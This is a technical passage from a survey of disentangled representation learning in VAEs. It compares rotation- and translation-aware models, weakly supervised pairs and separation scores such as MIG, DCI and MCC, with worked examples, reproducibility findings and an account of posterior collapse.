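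The human bodies were computer-generated and varied in thickness and arm position. The perspective code was meant to capture thickness, and the appearance code was meant to capture arm position. Despite the score of 0.94, Detlefsen and Hauberg acknowledged that the separation was incomplete. In the traversals, each code changed mainly, but not only, its own factor.

The boundary between the two codes depends on which class of transformations the designer chooses. On MNIST, the appearance code contained both bent and straight versions of the digit 1, because the simple transformations can't straighten a bent stroke. Detlefsen and Hauberg do not count this as an error, since they define appearance as whatever remains after the transformation. VITAE also separates transformations less finely than spatial-VAE, because a network computes the transformation from the perspective code, so one axis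 of that code may turn and stretch the picture at once.

### Why angles are harder to infer than positions

Spatial-VAE restricts θ to rotating the image but does not restrict what z encodes, so z can also encode a digit's rotation. If the encoder fails to infer the angle, the model can still reconstruct the image by storing the angle in z.

Nasiri and Bepler (2022), in *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE*, found that this can happen. They trained spatial-VAE and their own model, TARGET-VAE, on two datasets of randomly shifted and rotated MNIST digits. The rotation angles had a standard deviation of 45 degrees in one dataset, and all angles were equally likely in the other. The table gives the correlation between the inferred and true values.

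| Model | Position, limited angles | Angle, limited angles | Position, all angles | Angle, all angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-VAE | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| TARGET-VAE, 4 orientations | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| TARGET-VAE, 8 orientations | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| TARGET-VAE, 16 orientations | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

When all angles were equally likely, spatial-VAE located the digits almost perfectly but did little better than chance at inferring their orientation. Its typical error was 98 degrees, compared with 104 for random guessing.

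An encoder can easily estimate position from the image's centre of mass, which is little more than a weighted sum of the pixel values. No such simple sum gives the angle, and there are two further obstacles. First, if the decoder draws a 7 that is 90 degrees off, turning it one degree in either direction may hardly change how well it overlaps the original, so training gets little indication of which way to turn it. Nasiri and Bepler describe the search for the angle as non-convex, which means it can get stuck at a wrong answer. Second, spatial-VAE stores the angle as a single number, which has to jump somewhere on the circle, just as a single axis does for position on a wrap-around screen. A smooth network has difficulty learning such a jump. When the angles are limited, few digits come near the jump, which is consistent with the better result of 0.56.

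TARGET-VAE keeps the coordinate-based decoder and changes the encoder. Like an ordinary convolutional network, the new encoder slides learned filters across the image, but it applies each filter at 4, 8 or 16 orientations. This produces a grid with one cell for each combination of position and orientation. For each cell, the encoder estimates a probability, a content code and a small correction to the angle. With eight orientations, for example, the cell for 135 degrees and a correction of −10 degrees give an angle of 125 degrees. When the digit turns, a different cell becomes the most likely, but its content code should match the previous cell's. The filters must be larger than the objects, so the designer has to know the objects' approximate size.

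Nasiri and Bepler removed parts of this encoder to find out which of them mattered. On the digits at all angles, with four orientations, they obtained these correlations with the true angle:

- Ordinary filters gave 0.005.
- Turned filters gave 0.005 when the network merged the orientations before estimating the angle.
- Separate cells for each orientation gave 0.008 when the model did not add the cell's own angle to the correction.
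- The complete encoder gave 0.80.

In addition to filters that respond to rotation, the model therefore needed a fixed starting angle for each cell, so that each correction had to cover only part of the circle. Moving from one cell to the next also handles the jump.

Despite these results, spatial-VAE can infer angles in some settings. It reached 0.92 on the simulated proteins, which also appeared at all angles. For that experiment, Bepler and colleagues held z at zero for the first two passes through the data so the model could not store the angle in it. They also repeatedly rotated the encoder's input by random known angles and subtracted those angles from its estimates. Nasiri and Bepler do not mention using either step for their baseline. The protein images also showed a single kind of object, whereas MNIST has ten digits in many handwriting styles.

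Better angle estimates also produced a cleaner content code. On the digits rotated to all angles, Nasiri and Bepler clustered the test images by their content codes and measured how many landed in the cluster for the right digit. With two content axes each, TARGET-VAE with 16 orientations placed 63 per cent correctly and spatial-VAE 28 per cent, while a β-VAE with four axes in all placed 18 per cent. Part of the remaining angle error comes from digits that look much the same after a half-turn. With 16 orientations, the average error was about 18 degrees for a 1 or an 8, which have this symmetry, but about 3 degrees for a 9.

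Kwon, Choi and Ryu (2023), in *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations*, reported that their model, IRL-INR, reached correlations of 0.999 for position and 0.989 for angle on digits at all angles. Their figures for spatial-VAE and TARGET-VAE are identical to Nasiri and Bepler's, so the comparison is probably not an independent test of those older models. IRL-INR is not a VAE, because it has no prior and no KL term. Like the older models, it generates images from coordinates, but a second network uses z to produce all the weights of the image-generating network.

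Kwon and colleagues note that with a coordinate-based decoder, the same object can still have different content codes at different angles. They therefore encode two randomly turned and shifted copies of every image and penalise any difference between the two content codes. A second penalty uses the image's centre of mass to define which pose counts as unturned. Without this second penalty, neither IRL-INR nor TARGET-VAE could reconstruct maps of defects on silicon wafers.

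As written, this last rule sets the angle by the direction from the centre of the frame to the centre of mass. If a digit moves from the right of the centre to above it without turning, the angle set by the rule changes by 90 degrees. This conflicts with the other two parts of the loss, which together require the angle to stay the same when the digit only moves.

### Pairs with a known transformation

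In IRL-INR, the designer makes the pairs by turning copies of an image. Pairs can also teach a model transformations that are too complicated to write into a decoder, such as turning a head in three dimensions when the photograph shows only one side. *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks* (Worrall, Garbin and colleagues, 2017) trains a network, again not a VAE, on pairs of images with a known transformation between them. The encoder turns the first image into a code, a "feature transform layer" multiplies the code by a matrix, and the decoder has to produce the second image from the result. The designer chooses the matrix for each transformation in advance, and the encoder and decoder learn to work with it.

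The matrix consists of rotation blocks, each acting on its own part of the code. For digits that turned and stretched in two directions, the code had 510 numbers, or 85 pairs for each of the three transformations. Turning the digit by 30 degrees rotates the 85 pairs assigned to turning by 30 degrees and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike turning, stretching does not return to its starting point, so the designers mapped its range onto half a circle to keep the smallest and largest sizes apart.

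Rotation blocks also yield quantities that don't depend on the transformation. Suppose two of the pairs are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. After a quarter-turn they are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is still 0.6. Worrall and colleagues used such products to classify digits at all angles, with an error rate of 2.14 per cent. The rate was 3.50 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network trained on additional rotated copies, and 1.16 per cent for the best network designed for rotation.

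The face experiment used 240 views of each of 1,000 synthetic heads, with known changes in pose and lighting. The trained network could turn and relight faces it had never seen, and a user could specify the change in degrees. When it turned faces beyond its training range of 43 degrees to either side, the nose and chin began to protrude, but lighting stayed realistic beyond its training range. The inverse graphics network from 2015 does not let a user set elevation in degrees, because the values on its elevation axis only roughly follow the angle.

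Worrall and colleagues call a code interpretable if its designers know and can apply the change to the code that corresponds to a given transformation of the image. Their code is interpretable by this definition, although none of its 510 numbers has a meaning on its own. The definition concerns exact control and doesn't require a person to be able to understand the code. The method needs labelled examples that span the whole range of each transformation, and it can't represent mirroring, which has no intermediate steps.

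### Pairs with unknown changes

Labels like these are available when a computer makes the images or a sensor records the movement. In ordinary video, two frames a moment apart usually share most of their factors, but nobody has labeled which ones. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) shows how to learn from such pairs when the designer knows only that each pair shares some factors and differs in others.

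The method encodes both images with the same encoder. For each axis i, it calculates δᵢ, the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. A small δᵢ suggests that the axis carries something the images share. The method counts δᵢ as small if it falls below a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest δᵢ. It replaces the two distributions on each axis below the threshold with their average, leaves the other axes unchanged, and decodes both images.

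Suppose that two images show the same heart in different places, and that σ is 0.2 on all axes. The means are −1 and 1 on the horizontal position axis, which gives δ = 50. They are 0.50 and 0.54 on the size axis, which gives δ = 0.02. The threshold is about 25, so the method sets the size mean to 0.52 in both images and leaves the two position means unchanged. If the size axis also carried information about position, the averaging would destroy it and the reconstructions would be less accurate. Training therefore moves everything that differs between the images onto the axes that the method does not average.

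The method can miss small changes. If the heart also turned slightly, so that the means on its angle axis differed by 0.9, δ for this axis would be about 10. That is below the threshold, so the method would average the two angles. It would then count one changed factor instead of two, although Locatello and colleagues state that the rule always finds the correct number once the encoder is disentangled.

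They also proved that pairs can make the factors identifiable, which single images cannot do on their own. In their theorem, the second image keeps a random subset of the first image's factors and draws new values for the other k, where k is fixed and known. The main condition is that every factor has some chance of being the only factor kept in both of two separate pairs.

With three factors and k = 1, a pair keeps position and size, position and hue, or size and hue. Position is the only factor kept in both of the first two kinds of pair, so an axis that stays constant in both can encode only position. For example, an axis that mixed position with hue would change in pairs where only the hue changed. By the theorem, any model that satisfies the same assumptions and matches the distribution of pairs exactly has one axis per factor, up to the order and scale of the axes.

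The theorem also requires unlimited data, independent and continuous factors, and images that determine their factors completely. Even dSprites doesn't meet the last requirement, because its squares and ellipses are symmetrical. Locatello and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not hold in practice and treat the proof as a guide to designing the method.

### The reference ambiguity

Even labelled pairs do not always provide this guarantee. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) studies pairs labelled with which factor changed, but not by how much. In its main example, both images show the same type of car from different viewpoints. The pairs are enough to learn a code for the type of car, because that part of the code has to be the same for both images. But the paper proves that the pairs don't determine a consistent code for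 the viewpoint.

Suppose there are two types of car, and all viewpoints between −180 and 180 degrees are equally likely. A model could store the true angle for the first type and the angle with its sign reversed for the second. The decoder also receives the type of car, so it can undo the reversal and draw every image correctly. The reversed angles have the same distribution as the true ones, so the model also generates pairs with the right distribution. But copying the viewpoint code from a car of the first type at 30 degrees to a car of the second type produces a car at −30 degrees. Szabó and colleagues call this the reference ambiguity, because each type of car has its own frame of reference.

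The ambiguity matters for interpretation because a traversal can hide it. For either type of car, moving along the viewpoint axis turns the car smoothly and changes nothing else. Someone who looked at only one type would describe the axis correctly for that type but be wrong about the other.

The pairs in this example don't meet Locatello and colleagues' main condition, because each pair shows the same type of car from different viewpoints. More varied pairs can solve this problem, though labels for the changed factor don't. For example, if some pairs showed different cars from the same viewpoint, the reversed code would give the two images in each of those pairs different values on an axis that should stay constant.

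Built-in geometry rules out the reversal, because the same change in θ turns every picture in the same direction. However, each kind of object could still have its own zero angle. Nasiri and Bepler note that TARGET-VAE might assign an angle of zero to an object that is turned by 90 degrees, and they subtracted such offsets when they calculated the model's errors in degrees. Their correlation of 0.93 covers all ten digits together, so the zero angles must have been fairly consistent across digits. The known relative angles in Worrall and colleagues' pairs also fix the direction of a turn but not its starting point.

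Szabó and colleagues report that the ambiguity often did not appear on synthetic datasets, and that whether it did depended on how complex the data was. A network that treats similar images similarly may tend to use one frame of reference for all of them, but the training loss does not require it to.

### Results with unlabelled pairs

Locatello and colleagues tested their method by training 6,000 models on pairs and comparing them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robot arm. The models trained on pairs consistently separated the factors better, and they usually did best with β = 1, without the heavier KL term that the β-VAE relies on.

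The pairs also let the researchers choose a good model without labels, which no unsupervised measure had reliably made possible. They selected the models with the lowest reconstruction error on pairs. These models were competitive with unsupervised ones, even when the researchers used the true factors to select the best of those.

The models separated factors better when fewer changed at once. On the robot-arm images, labels identifying the changed factor generally helped when only that factor had changed. An older method that relied on these labels did worse when other factors had also changed, because it forced the model to treat factors that differed as shared.

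Locatello and colleagues made all these pairs by drawing new values for randomly chosen factors from complete grids of labelled images, so the factors changed independently and each stayed the same in some pairs. Pairs of video frames may lack this variety. If a robot's arm casts a shadow that moves whenever the arm does, no pair shows one moving without the other, and nothing in the data would lead the method to put them on separate axes. The researchers left tests on real data with unknown factors to future work.

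## How separation is scored, and where the scores fail

Claims that one model separates factors better than another usually rest on a separation score, which compares a model's codes with the true factors of a labelled dataset. Researchers use many such scores, partly because "separated" can refer to three properties: each axis encodes only one factor, each factor is encoded on only one axis, or the code keeps enough information to recover every factor's value.

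A code can have one of these properties and lack the others. If two axes encode horizontal position and nothing else, each axis carries only one factor, but position is split between them. A code that gives position its own axis but doesn't encode hue has separated position cleanly but lost information. Rotating a good code by 45 degrees keeps all the information but mixes the factors across axes.

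### The scores and a worked example

Suppose that images vary in position p, size s and hue h, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. An encoder turns each image into a code with three axes:

z₁ = p

z₂ = 0.95p + 0.32s

z₃ = 0.71p + 0.71s

Each axis has a variance of 1, so squaring the coefficients of p, s and h gives each factor's share of that variance. The shares are (1, 0, 0) for z₁, (0.9, 0.1, 0) for z₂ and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for z₃. This is a poor code because only position has an axis to itself and no axis encodes hue.

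The oldest of the common scores is the one that Higgins and colleagues introduced with the β-VAE. Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, set it out as an algorithm:

1. Choose one factor at random.
2. Draw L pairs of images. The two images in a pair share the value of the chosen factor, and their other factors are random.
3. Encode the images, take the absolute difference between the two means on each axis, and average these differences over the L pairs.
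4. Repeat this many times, and train a linear classifier to work out from the averages which factor the pairs shared.

The β-VAE score is the classifier's accuracy on new data. If one axis carries only position, the difference on that axis is zero whenever the pairs share position, so the classifier can easily identify position as the shared factor. For the example code, the averages are about (0, 0.36, 0.80) when the pairs share position, (1.13, 1.07, 0.80) when they share size and (1.13, 1.13, 1.13) when they share hue. If L is large, these averages hardly vary, so a linear classifier can distinguish the three cases every time. The code therefore scores 100 per cent, even though the classifier can only recognise hue by elimination. Kim and Mnih had noticed that the score can be perfect when a model has separated all the factors but one.

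Their own FactorVAE score replaces the classifier with a vote. Each round fixes one factor and encodes a batch of images in which the others vary. After dividing each axis by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, it finds the axis with the lowest variance and gives that axis one vote for the fixed factor. After many rounds, each axis is assigned the factor for which it has the most votes, and the score is the proportion of rounds in which the selected axis is assigned to the fixed factor. In the example, fixing position always selects z₁ and fixing size always selects z₃. Fixing hue has no effect on the axes, so each of the three is equally likely to be selected, and only z₂ is correct. The score is (1 + 1 + ⅓)/3, or 0.78.

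Both scores test, rather loosely, whether each axis carries one factor. Chen and colleagues' mutual information gap (MIG) tests whether each factor sits on one axis. For each factor v, it takes the two axes that reveal the most about v and calculates

[I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v)] / H(v)

where I is the mutual information and H(v) is the factor's entropy, which is the most that any axis could reveal. MIG is the average of this gap over the factors. The calculation sorts continuous values into bins. With 20 equally full bins per factor, H(v) is 3.0 nats, and the gaps in the example are about 0.62 for position, 0.10 for size and 0 for hue. MIG is then 0.24.

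SAP (separated attribute predictability), which Kumar and colleagues devised for DIP-VAE, uses the same idea with a simpler measure. A model, usually linear, predicts each factor from each axis alone, and the factor's score is the gap in accuracy between the best two axes. For continuous factors, accuracy is the squared correlation. In the example, the gaps are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for position, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for size and 0 for hue, which average 0.17. Neither MIG nor SAP measures whether a factor's best axis also carries information about other factors.

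In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed scoring the three properties separately, as disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). DCI trains a probe, such as a sparse linear regression or a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from the whole code. The probe yields a table of importances with one row per axis and one column per factor. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write the disentanglement of axis i as

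Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ) / ln K

where K is the number of factors, pᵢ is the axis's row of importances, rescaled to add up to 1, and H is the entropy of that row. An axis that matters for one factor scores 1, and an axis that matters equally for all of them scores 0.

For simplicity, this calculation uses the shares of variance in the example as the importances. A real probe uses all the axes at once and would give other numbers, because z₁ alone determines position. The row for z₂, (0.9, 0.1, 0), has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and ln 3 is 1.099, so z₂ scores 1 − 0.325/1.099 = 0.70. The score is 1 for z₁ and 0.37 for z₃. The overall score weights each axis by its total importance. The totals are equal here, so DCI disentanglement is the plain average, 0.69.

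Completeness applies the same formula to the columns. Position is spread over all three axes and scores 0.04, while size is mostly on z₃ and scores 0.59. The column for hue is empty, so it gets no weight. Position accounts for 80 per cent of the total importance, so completeness is 0.15. Informativeness is the average accuracy of the probe's predictions. The code determines position and size exactly but contains no information about hue, so the average is 0.67. Many researchers report only informativeness, under the name R², the share of the factors' variance that a regression can explain.

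The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different axis, using the pairing with the highest total correlation (ignoring signs), and averages the correlations. It tests for a one-to-one match between axes and factors. In the example, the best pairing matches position with z₁ and size with z₃, which leaves z₂ for hue. The correlations are 1, 0.71 and 0, so MCC is 0.57. A version based on ranks also counts an axis as a match if it follows its factor along a rising or falling curve.

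| Score | What it mainly tests | Example code |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score, large L | One factor per axis | 1.00 |
| FactorVAE score | One factor per axis | 0.78 |
| DCI disentanglement | One factor per axis | 0.69 |
| DCI informativeness, or R² | Information kept | 0.67 |
| MCC | One-to-one match | 0.57 |
| MIG | One axis per factor | 0.24 |
| SAP | One axis per factor | 0.17 |
| DCI completeness | One axis per factor | 0.15 |

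A paper that reported only one of these numbers could present the same code as anything from a failure to a complete success.

### Rotation on two axes

MIG, SAP and completeness give lower scores when a factor is encoded on two axes. This penalizes continuous codes for circular factors, such as rotation or an object's position on a wrap-around screen, because following a full cycle without a jump requires two axes, such as cos θ and sin θ.

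Suppose an object can take 64 equally likely angles, evenly spaced around the circle from 0, and a model encodes the angle θ as cos θ on one axis and sin θ on another. The entropy of the angle is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Except at 0 and 180 degrees, each value of cos θ fits two angles, θ and −θ. Knowing cos θ therefore leaves an average uncertainty of (62/64) × ln 2, or 0.67 nats, so the cosine axis carries 3.49 nats of information about the angle. The sine axis carries the same amount, because sine is cosine shifted by a quarter-turn. The gap between the two best axes is therefore zero, and rotation contributes nothing to MIG. In a trained model the two axes would differ slightly, and the gap would be close to zero. Yet the two axes together determine the angle exactly and carry no other information.

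Other scores rate this code very differently. If a second circular factor has its own cosine and sine, and the probe relies equally on both axes of each pair, DCI disentanglement is 1 and completeness is 0.5. Joshi and colleagues measured codes of this kind and found DCI disentanglement close to 1. MCC was about 0.85 because neither axis alone varies linearly with the angle. When they spread each factor over ten axes, MCC fell to about 0.65, although the factors were still fully recoverable. LBM-VAE, which allows two axes to share wall hue, is at a similar disadvantage on MIG.

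A low MIG is reasonable if the aim is a code that people can inspect one axis at a time. Under the symmetry-based definition, however, a good model should learn the cosine and sine. The choice of score therefore determines, before any training, whether this code counts as disentangled.

### High scores with poor traversals

Higgins and colleagues reported that their β-VAE scored 99.2 per cent on dSprites, compared with 61.6 per cent for a plain VAE. When Fil and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they noticed that Higgins and colleagues had left shape out of the scoring and discarded the worse half of their training runs. The original paper mentions these decisions only in its appendix.

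Fil and colleagues kept all their runs and calculated the score with and without shape. The table gives their median scores, in per cent, for fully connected networks like the original ones, with four training runs per setting.

| Method | All five factors | Without shape | Original result, without shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 63.8 | 81.4 | 61.6 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 76.6 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| β-VAE, β = 10 | 79.7 | 88.8 | not reported |
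| PCA | 71.5 | 89.9 | 84.9 |
| Independent component analysis | 69.4 | 84.1 | 42.0 |

The β-VAE still beat the plain VAE, but by much less than in the original paper. PCA, a decades-old linear method, came within about five points of the best β-VAE. Independent component analysis scored twice as high as in the original paper, which Fil and colleagues attribute to careful tuning. The original weak baseline had apparently made the β-VAE look better than it was. The scores for β = 4 also varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so four runs are too few to determine which β is best.

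With convolutional networks, the scores were often close to 100 per cent without shape and around 90 per cent with it. Fil and colleagues then looked at latent traversals from high-scoring models and found that generally only two of the five factors were learned well, and even those might have been mixed with others. They judged a few example traversals by eye and did not test users, so "two of five" is not a precise measurement. A model with mixed axes can still score highly, as the worked example shows, because the classifier needs only a recognisable pattern of average differences for each factor.

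The score also depends on L, the number of pairs in each average, so a researcher can raise a model's score without changing the model. Higgins and colleagues recommended no value for L. When Fil and colleagues raised it from 16 to 256, the average scores went up, especially for PCA and independent component analysis, and the different β-VAEs became harder to tell apart. In the worked example, the averages for shared size and shared hue differ mainly on z₃, by 0.33. With 16 pairs, chance moves the z₃ average by up to about 0.2, so the classifier makes mistakes, which disappear with 256 pairs because the average then moves by only about 0.05.

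The type of classifier made little difference to the score. Higgins and colleagues had required a linear one, in case a more powerful classifier did the disentangling itself. On dSprites, the average score over all β settings was 78 per cent with one linear classifier and 81 per cent with another, and the averages for two non-linear classifiers fell between these.

On a harder dataset, rendered images of a robot arm that vary in seven factors, the average was only about 35 per cent. The best setting there was β = 0.1, well below the value of 1 used in a plain VAE. Fil and colleagues suspect that a model must reconstruct its images well before it can separate their factors.

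### Tests on codes with known properties

When a trained model gets a surprising score, either the model or the scoring method could be at fault. To rule out the model, Joshi and colleagues drew factor values from a distribution they had chosen and calculated the codes by formula instead of training encoders. They therefore knew exactly how well each code separated the factors. Most tests used five factors and 1,000 samples, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

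The simplest code was a rescaled copy of each factor, for which every score should be 1. Others applied a smooth nonlinear function to each factor, mixed the factors linearly, left some out, or spread factors over extra axes. One code consisted of random numbers, for which every score should be 0. The main comparison covered MCC, DCI disentanglement and R², with MIG and several newer scores added. It did not include the β-VAE score, the FactorVAE score or SAP.

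**Correlated factors.** Suppose that two axes mix position and size:

z₁ = p + 0.8s

z₂ = 0.8p + s

If position and size have a correlation of ρ, each axis correlates with its matching factor at

(1 + 0.8ρ) / √(1.64 + 1.6ρ)

For the same mixed code, MCC is 0.78 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.9. It rises because the factors become so similar that a mixture of them resembles either one. In the experiments, MCC reached 0.97 for mixed codes. DCI disentanglement did not have this problem, but it fell almost to zero with even moderate mixing, so it could hardly distinguish a mixed code from a useless one. MIG failed in the opposite direction, giving a perfectly separated code about 0.8 when the factors were independent but only about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99. Full grids such as dSprites avoid these correlations by including every combination of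 factor values, but most real datasets do not.

MCC stayed at 1 even when the code had lost every factor but one, because a one-axis code has only one pair to average. R² correctly fell in proportion to the number of independent factors lost. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 with unlimited data as long as the remaining factors are cleanly represented, and they report a perfect score with nine of ten factors lost. The missing factors have no importance for any axis, so they have no weight in the average, like hue in the worked example.

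In discussing the experiment, they nevertheless describe DCI disentanglement as declining steadily as independent factors disappear. The difference may come from the probe, because some tree-based probes rescale the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, even those missing from the code, so missing factors do lower the score.

A code can sometimes drop a factor without losing information. If a dataset records size on both an ordinary and a cubic scale, for example, the code needs only one of them. R² and DCI disentanglement accounted for this kind of redundancy. None of the scores accounted for redundancy when a factor depended on two others, as the voltage across a resistor depends on current and resistance.

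**More axes than factors.** MCC and DCI disentanglement still distinguished mixed codes from separated ones when there were twice as many axes as factors. This is reassuring because VAEs typically have ten axes for five or six factors. With more axes, the scores drifted. DCI disentanglement for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 axes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. R² dropped sharply for codes whose extra axes were non-linear combinations of several factors. Every score was consistent only for codes whose extra axes were rescaled copies of single factors.

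**Random codes.** MCC looks for the best match among many correlations, some of which are high by chance. It gave random numbers a score of 0.83 when there were half as many axes as samples, while R² stayed near zero. Joshi and colleagues estimate the effect as at least about

√(2 ln m / n)

for m axes and n samples. For ten axes this is 0.48 with 20 samples but only 0.02 with 10,000, so it should not matter for a VAE scored on a large labelled dataset. They advise against trusting MCC when the number of axes exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. By their own formula, though, 500 axes and 1,000 samples give only 0.11, so the ratio alone is a poor guide.

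The table shows their overall verdict on whether each score behaved correctly.

| Situation | MCC | DCI disentanglement | R² | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated factors | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Lost factors | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| More axes than factors | No | No | No | No |
| Random code | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, DCI disentanglement and R² all reliable when the factors are independent and there is exactly one axis per factor. For correlated factors, they recommend R². But a linear R² does not change when the axes are rotated or mixed without losing information, so it can't show whether a code is separated.

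They acknowledge that their codes, unlike a VAE's, contain no encoder noise and no discrete factors such as shape, so the exact figures may not carry over to trained VAEs. But the failures they derived from the formulas themselves, such as the effect of correlation on MCC, don't depend on how a code is produced.

### Scoring without the true factors

Every score described so far requires the true value of each factor, which ordinary photographs and medical records don't include. Locatello found that choosing between models was difficult in practice without labels. Lang and colleagues, who developed bfVAE, propose a score based on how differently the axes affect the model's output.

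Their main method automates the latent traversal. For each data item, it traverses every axis in turn and records how much each output feature (a pixel in an image or a column in a table) varies. Averaging over the data gives each axis a profile of how strongly it affects every feature.

A single training run is an unreliable basis for this, so Lang and colleagues train each model ten times (five for CelebA) and average the profiles. The order of the axes is arbitrary, however. The axis for horizontal position may be the third in one run and the seventh in another, and averaging them by number would produce nonsense. They therefore align the axes first:

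1. In each run, sort the axes into two groups by their average KL term. The group with the higher average contains the informative axes, and the rest have collapsed or nearly so.
2. Take the run with the most informative axes as the reference.
3. Correlate the profiles of its informative axes with those from another run, match the pair with the highest correlation, and set that pair aside. Repeat until no remaining correlation exceeds a chosen threshold.
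4. Renumber the other run's axes to fit the reference, and do the same for all the remaining runs.

The axes are easy to sort into groups when their KL terms are far apart. In one model trained on MNIST, seven axes had an average KL term of about 8 nats and the other eight about 0.003. The matching takes the best available pair at each step, so it may miss the best set of pairs overall. Lang and colleagues have not yet compared it with methods that optimise the whole set.

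From the averaged profiles they calculate a latent space separation index (LSSI). Its core compares the profiles a and b of two axes:

Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / Σ (aᵢ + bᵢ)

where i runs over the features. Two axes that affect different features score 1, and two with the same profile score 0. The profiles (3, 1) and (1, 3) give (2 + 2)/8, or 0.5. The index combines all pairs of axes, then lowers the result if the axes leave many features unaffected or if one or two axes do most of the work. Because it comes from averaged profiles, it does not show how much the runs differed.

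Lang and colleagues checked the index on two artificial tables, one with 15 columns generated from four known factors and one with 100 columns generated from six. The index rises and falls with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores less consistently than they report. On the smaller table, the β-VAE had the lowest index of six models, at 0.37, but the third-highest FactorVAE score, at 0.89. On the larger table, four of the six models had perfect results on both older scores, so that table provides little basis for comparing those scores with the index.

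The index also depends on how the profiles are made. Lang and colleagues' second method uses a sparse regression to predict each axis from the features and needs no decoder. With those profiles, the β-VAE's index on the smaller table was 0.91 instead of 0.37. They recommend the traversal method as the default, partly because the regression was too slow for CelebA. Traversal was also slow, taking about an hour for one CelebA model, compared with four minutes for training.

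On images the index was low for every model. bfVAE scored highest, with 0.18 on MNIST and 0.12 on CelebA, compared with 0.91 on the larger artificial table. Lang and colleagues attribute lower values on real data to its noise and complexity, but for images they are also partly due to how the index is defined. The index is higher when axes affect different features, which suits a table where each factor controls its own block of columns. In a picture of a heart, position and size both change the pixels along the outline, and hue changes pixels that position also affects. Even a perfect code for these factors would have overlapping profiles and an index well below 1. For images, the index therefore gives higher scores to axes that act on separate regions than to axes that perform separate transformations.

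The profiles can be useful without the index. In a dataset of white wines, one axis mainly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide. Someone who knows wine can recognise the first as acidity and relate the second to flavour. On MNIST, moving along one of the informative axes turned a digit into a 2, a 3 and an 8. That axis's profile shows which pixels change, but not whether the change has a simple description.

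## How many transformations can be separated

Most separation scores come from datasets with five or six known factors, such as dSprites and 3D Shapes. Street photographs vary in far more ways, so it matters whether the same methods would work with twenty factors or a hundred. A model with ten latent axes can't give eleven factors an axis each. The theoretical papers discussed below describe conditions under which separation fails, some of which can arise with only one or two transformations, but they don't give a maximum number. Even if a model separated every factor, people would still have difficulty using many controls.

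### Axes that collapse

A factor can have its own axis only if the model uses that axis. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) works out when a linear VAE uses an axis. The decoder in a linear VAE adds up fixed patterns of pixels and assumes noise of variance s in every pixel.

At its optimum, a linear VAE assigns its axes to the PCA directions with the largest variances, but only where the variance is greater than s. If the variance along a direction is less than s, the assumed noise already accounts for more variation than the data have. Using an axis for that direction would make the fit worse, so the axis collapses.

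Weighting the KL term by β is equivalent to multiplying the noise by β, so the threshold in a linear β-VAE is βs. Suppose a dataset varies along four directions, with variances of 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3, and s is 0.5. With β = 1, three axes survive, because only 0.3 is below the threshold. With β = 3, the threshold is 1.5 and two axes survive.

An axis whose direction has a variance v above the threshold has an average KL term of ½ ln(v/βs), which gives these values in nats:

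| β | Threshold | Variance 5 | Variance 2 | Variance 0.8 | Variance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger β reduces the information on every axis and eliminates the weakest axes first. This makes many factors hard to separate, because the large β that the β-VAE relies on to separate strong factors can delete factors that change only a few pixels.

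Lucas and colleagues proved that in a linear VAE, the training objective has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood. The KL term therefore adds none, although researchers often blame it for collapse because it is zero for a collapsed axis. Training gets stuck with collapsed axes when the noise variance is fixed too high, and many public implementations fix it at 1.

A linear model can start using an axis it had left unused if it learns the noise variance. Suppose a model with three axes starts with s = 1 and uses only the axes for the variances of 5 and 2. The best noise variance is then the average of the two remaining variances, (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. This is less than 0.8, so the third axis becomes worth using, and the noise variance falls to 0.3.

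To see whether deep VAEs behave similarly, Lucas and colleagues trained models with 200 latent axes on MNIST. They counted an axis as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99 per cent of the images. With the noise variance fixed at 10, about 90 per cent of the axes collapsed, which left roughly 20 in use. The proportion fell to 27 per cent at a variance of 1, 3 per cent at 0.1 and zero at 0.01. On CelebA, with 500 axes, the proportion did not fall steadily with the variance. It was 81 per cent at 10, 3 per cent at 1 and 33 per cent at 0.1.

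Learning the noise variance helped less than the linear theory predicts. On MNIST the variance always ended between about 1.2 and 1.3, but 23 to 74 per cent of the axes collapsed, depending on its starting value. The number of usable axes therefore depends on how training begins as well as on the data.

These counts are only upper limits on the number of separated factors, because an active axis can still mix several factors. Nobody has identified anything close to 150 separate factors in handwritten digits.

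### Sums and differences

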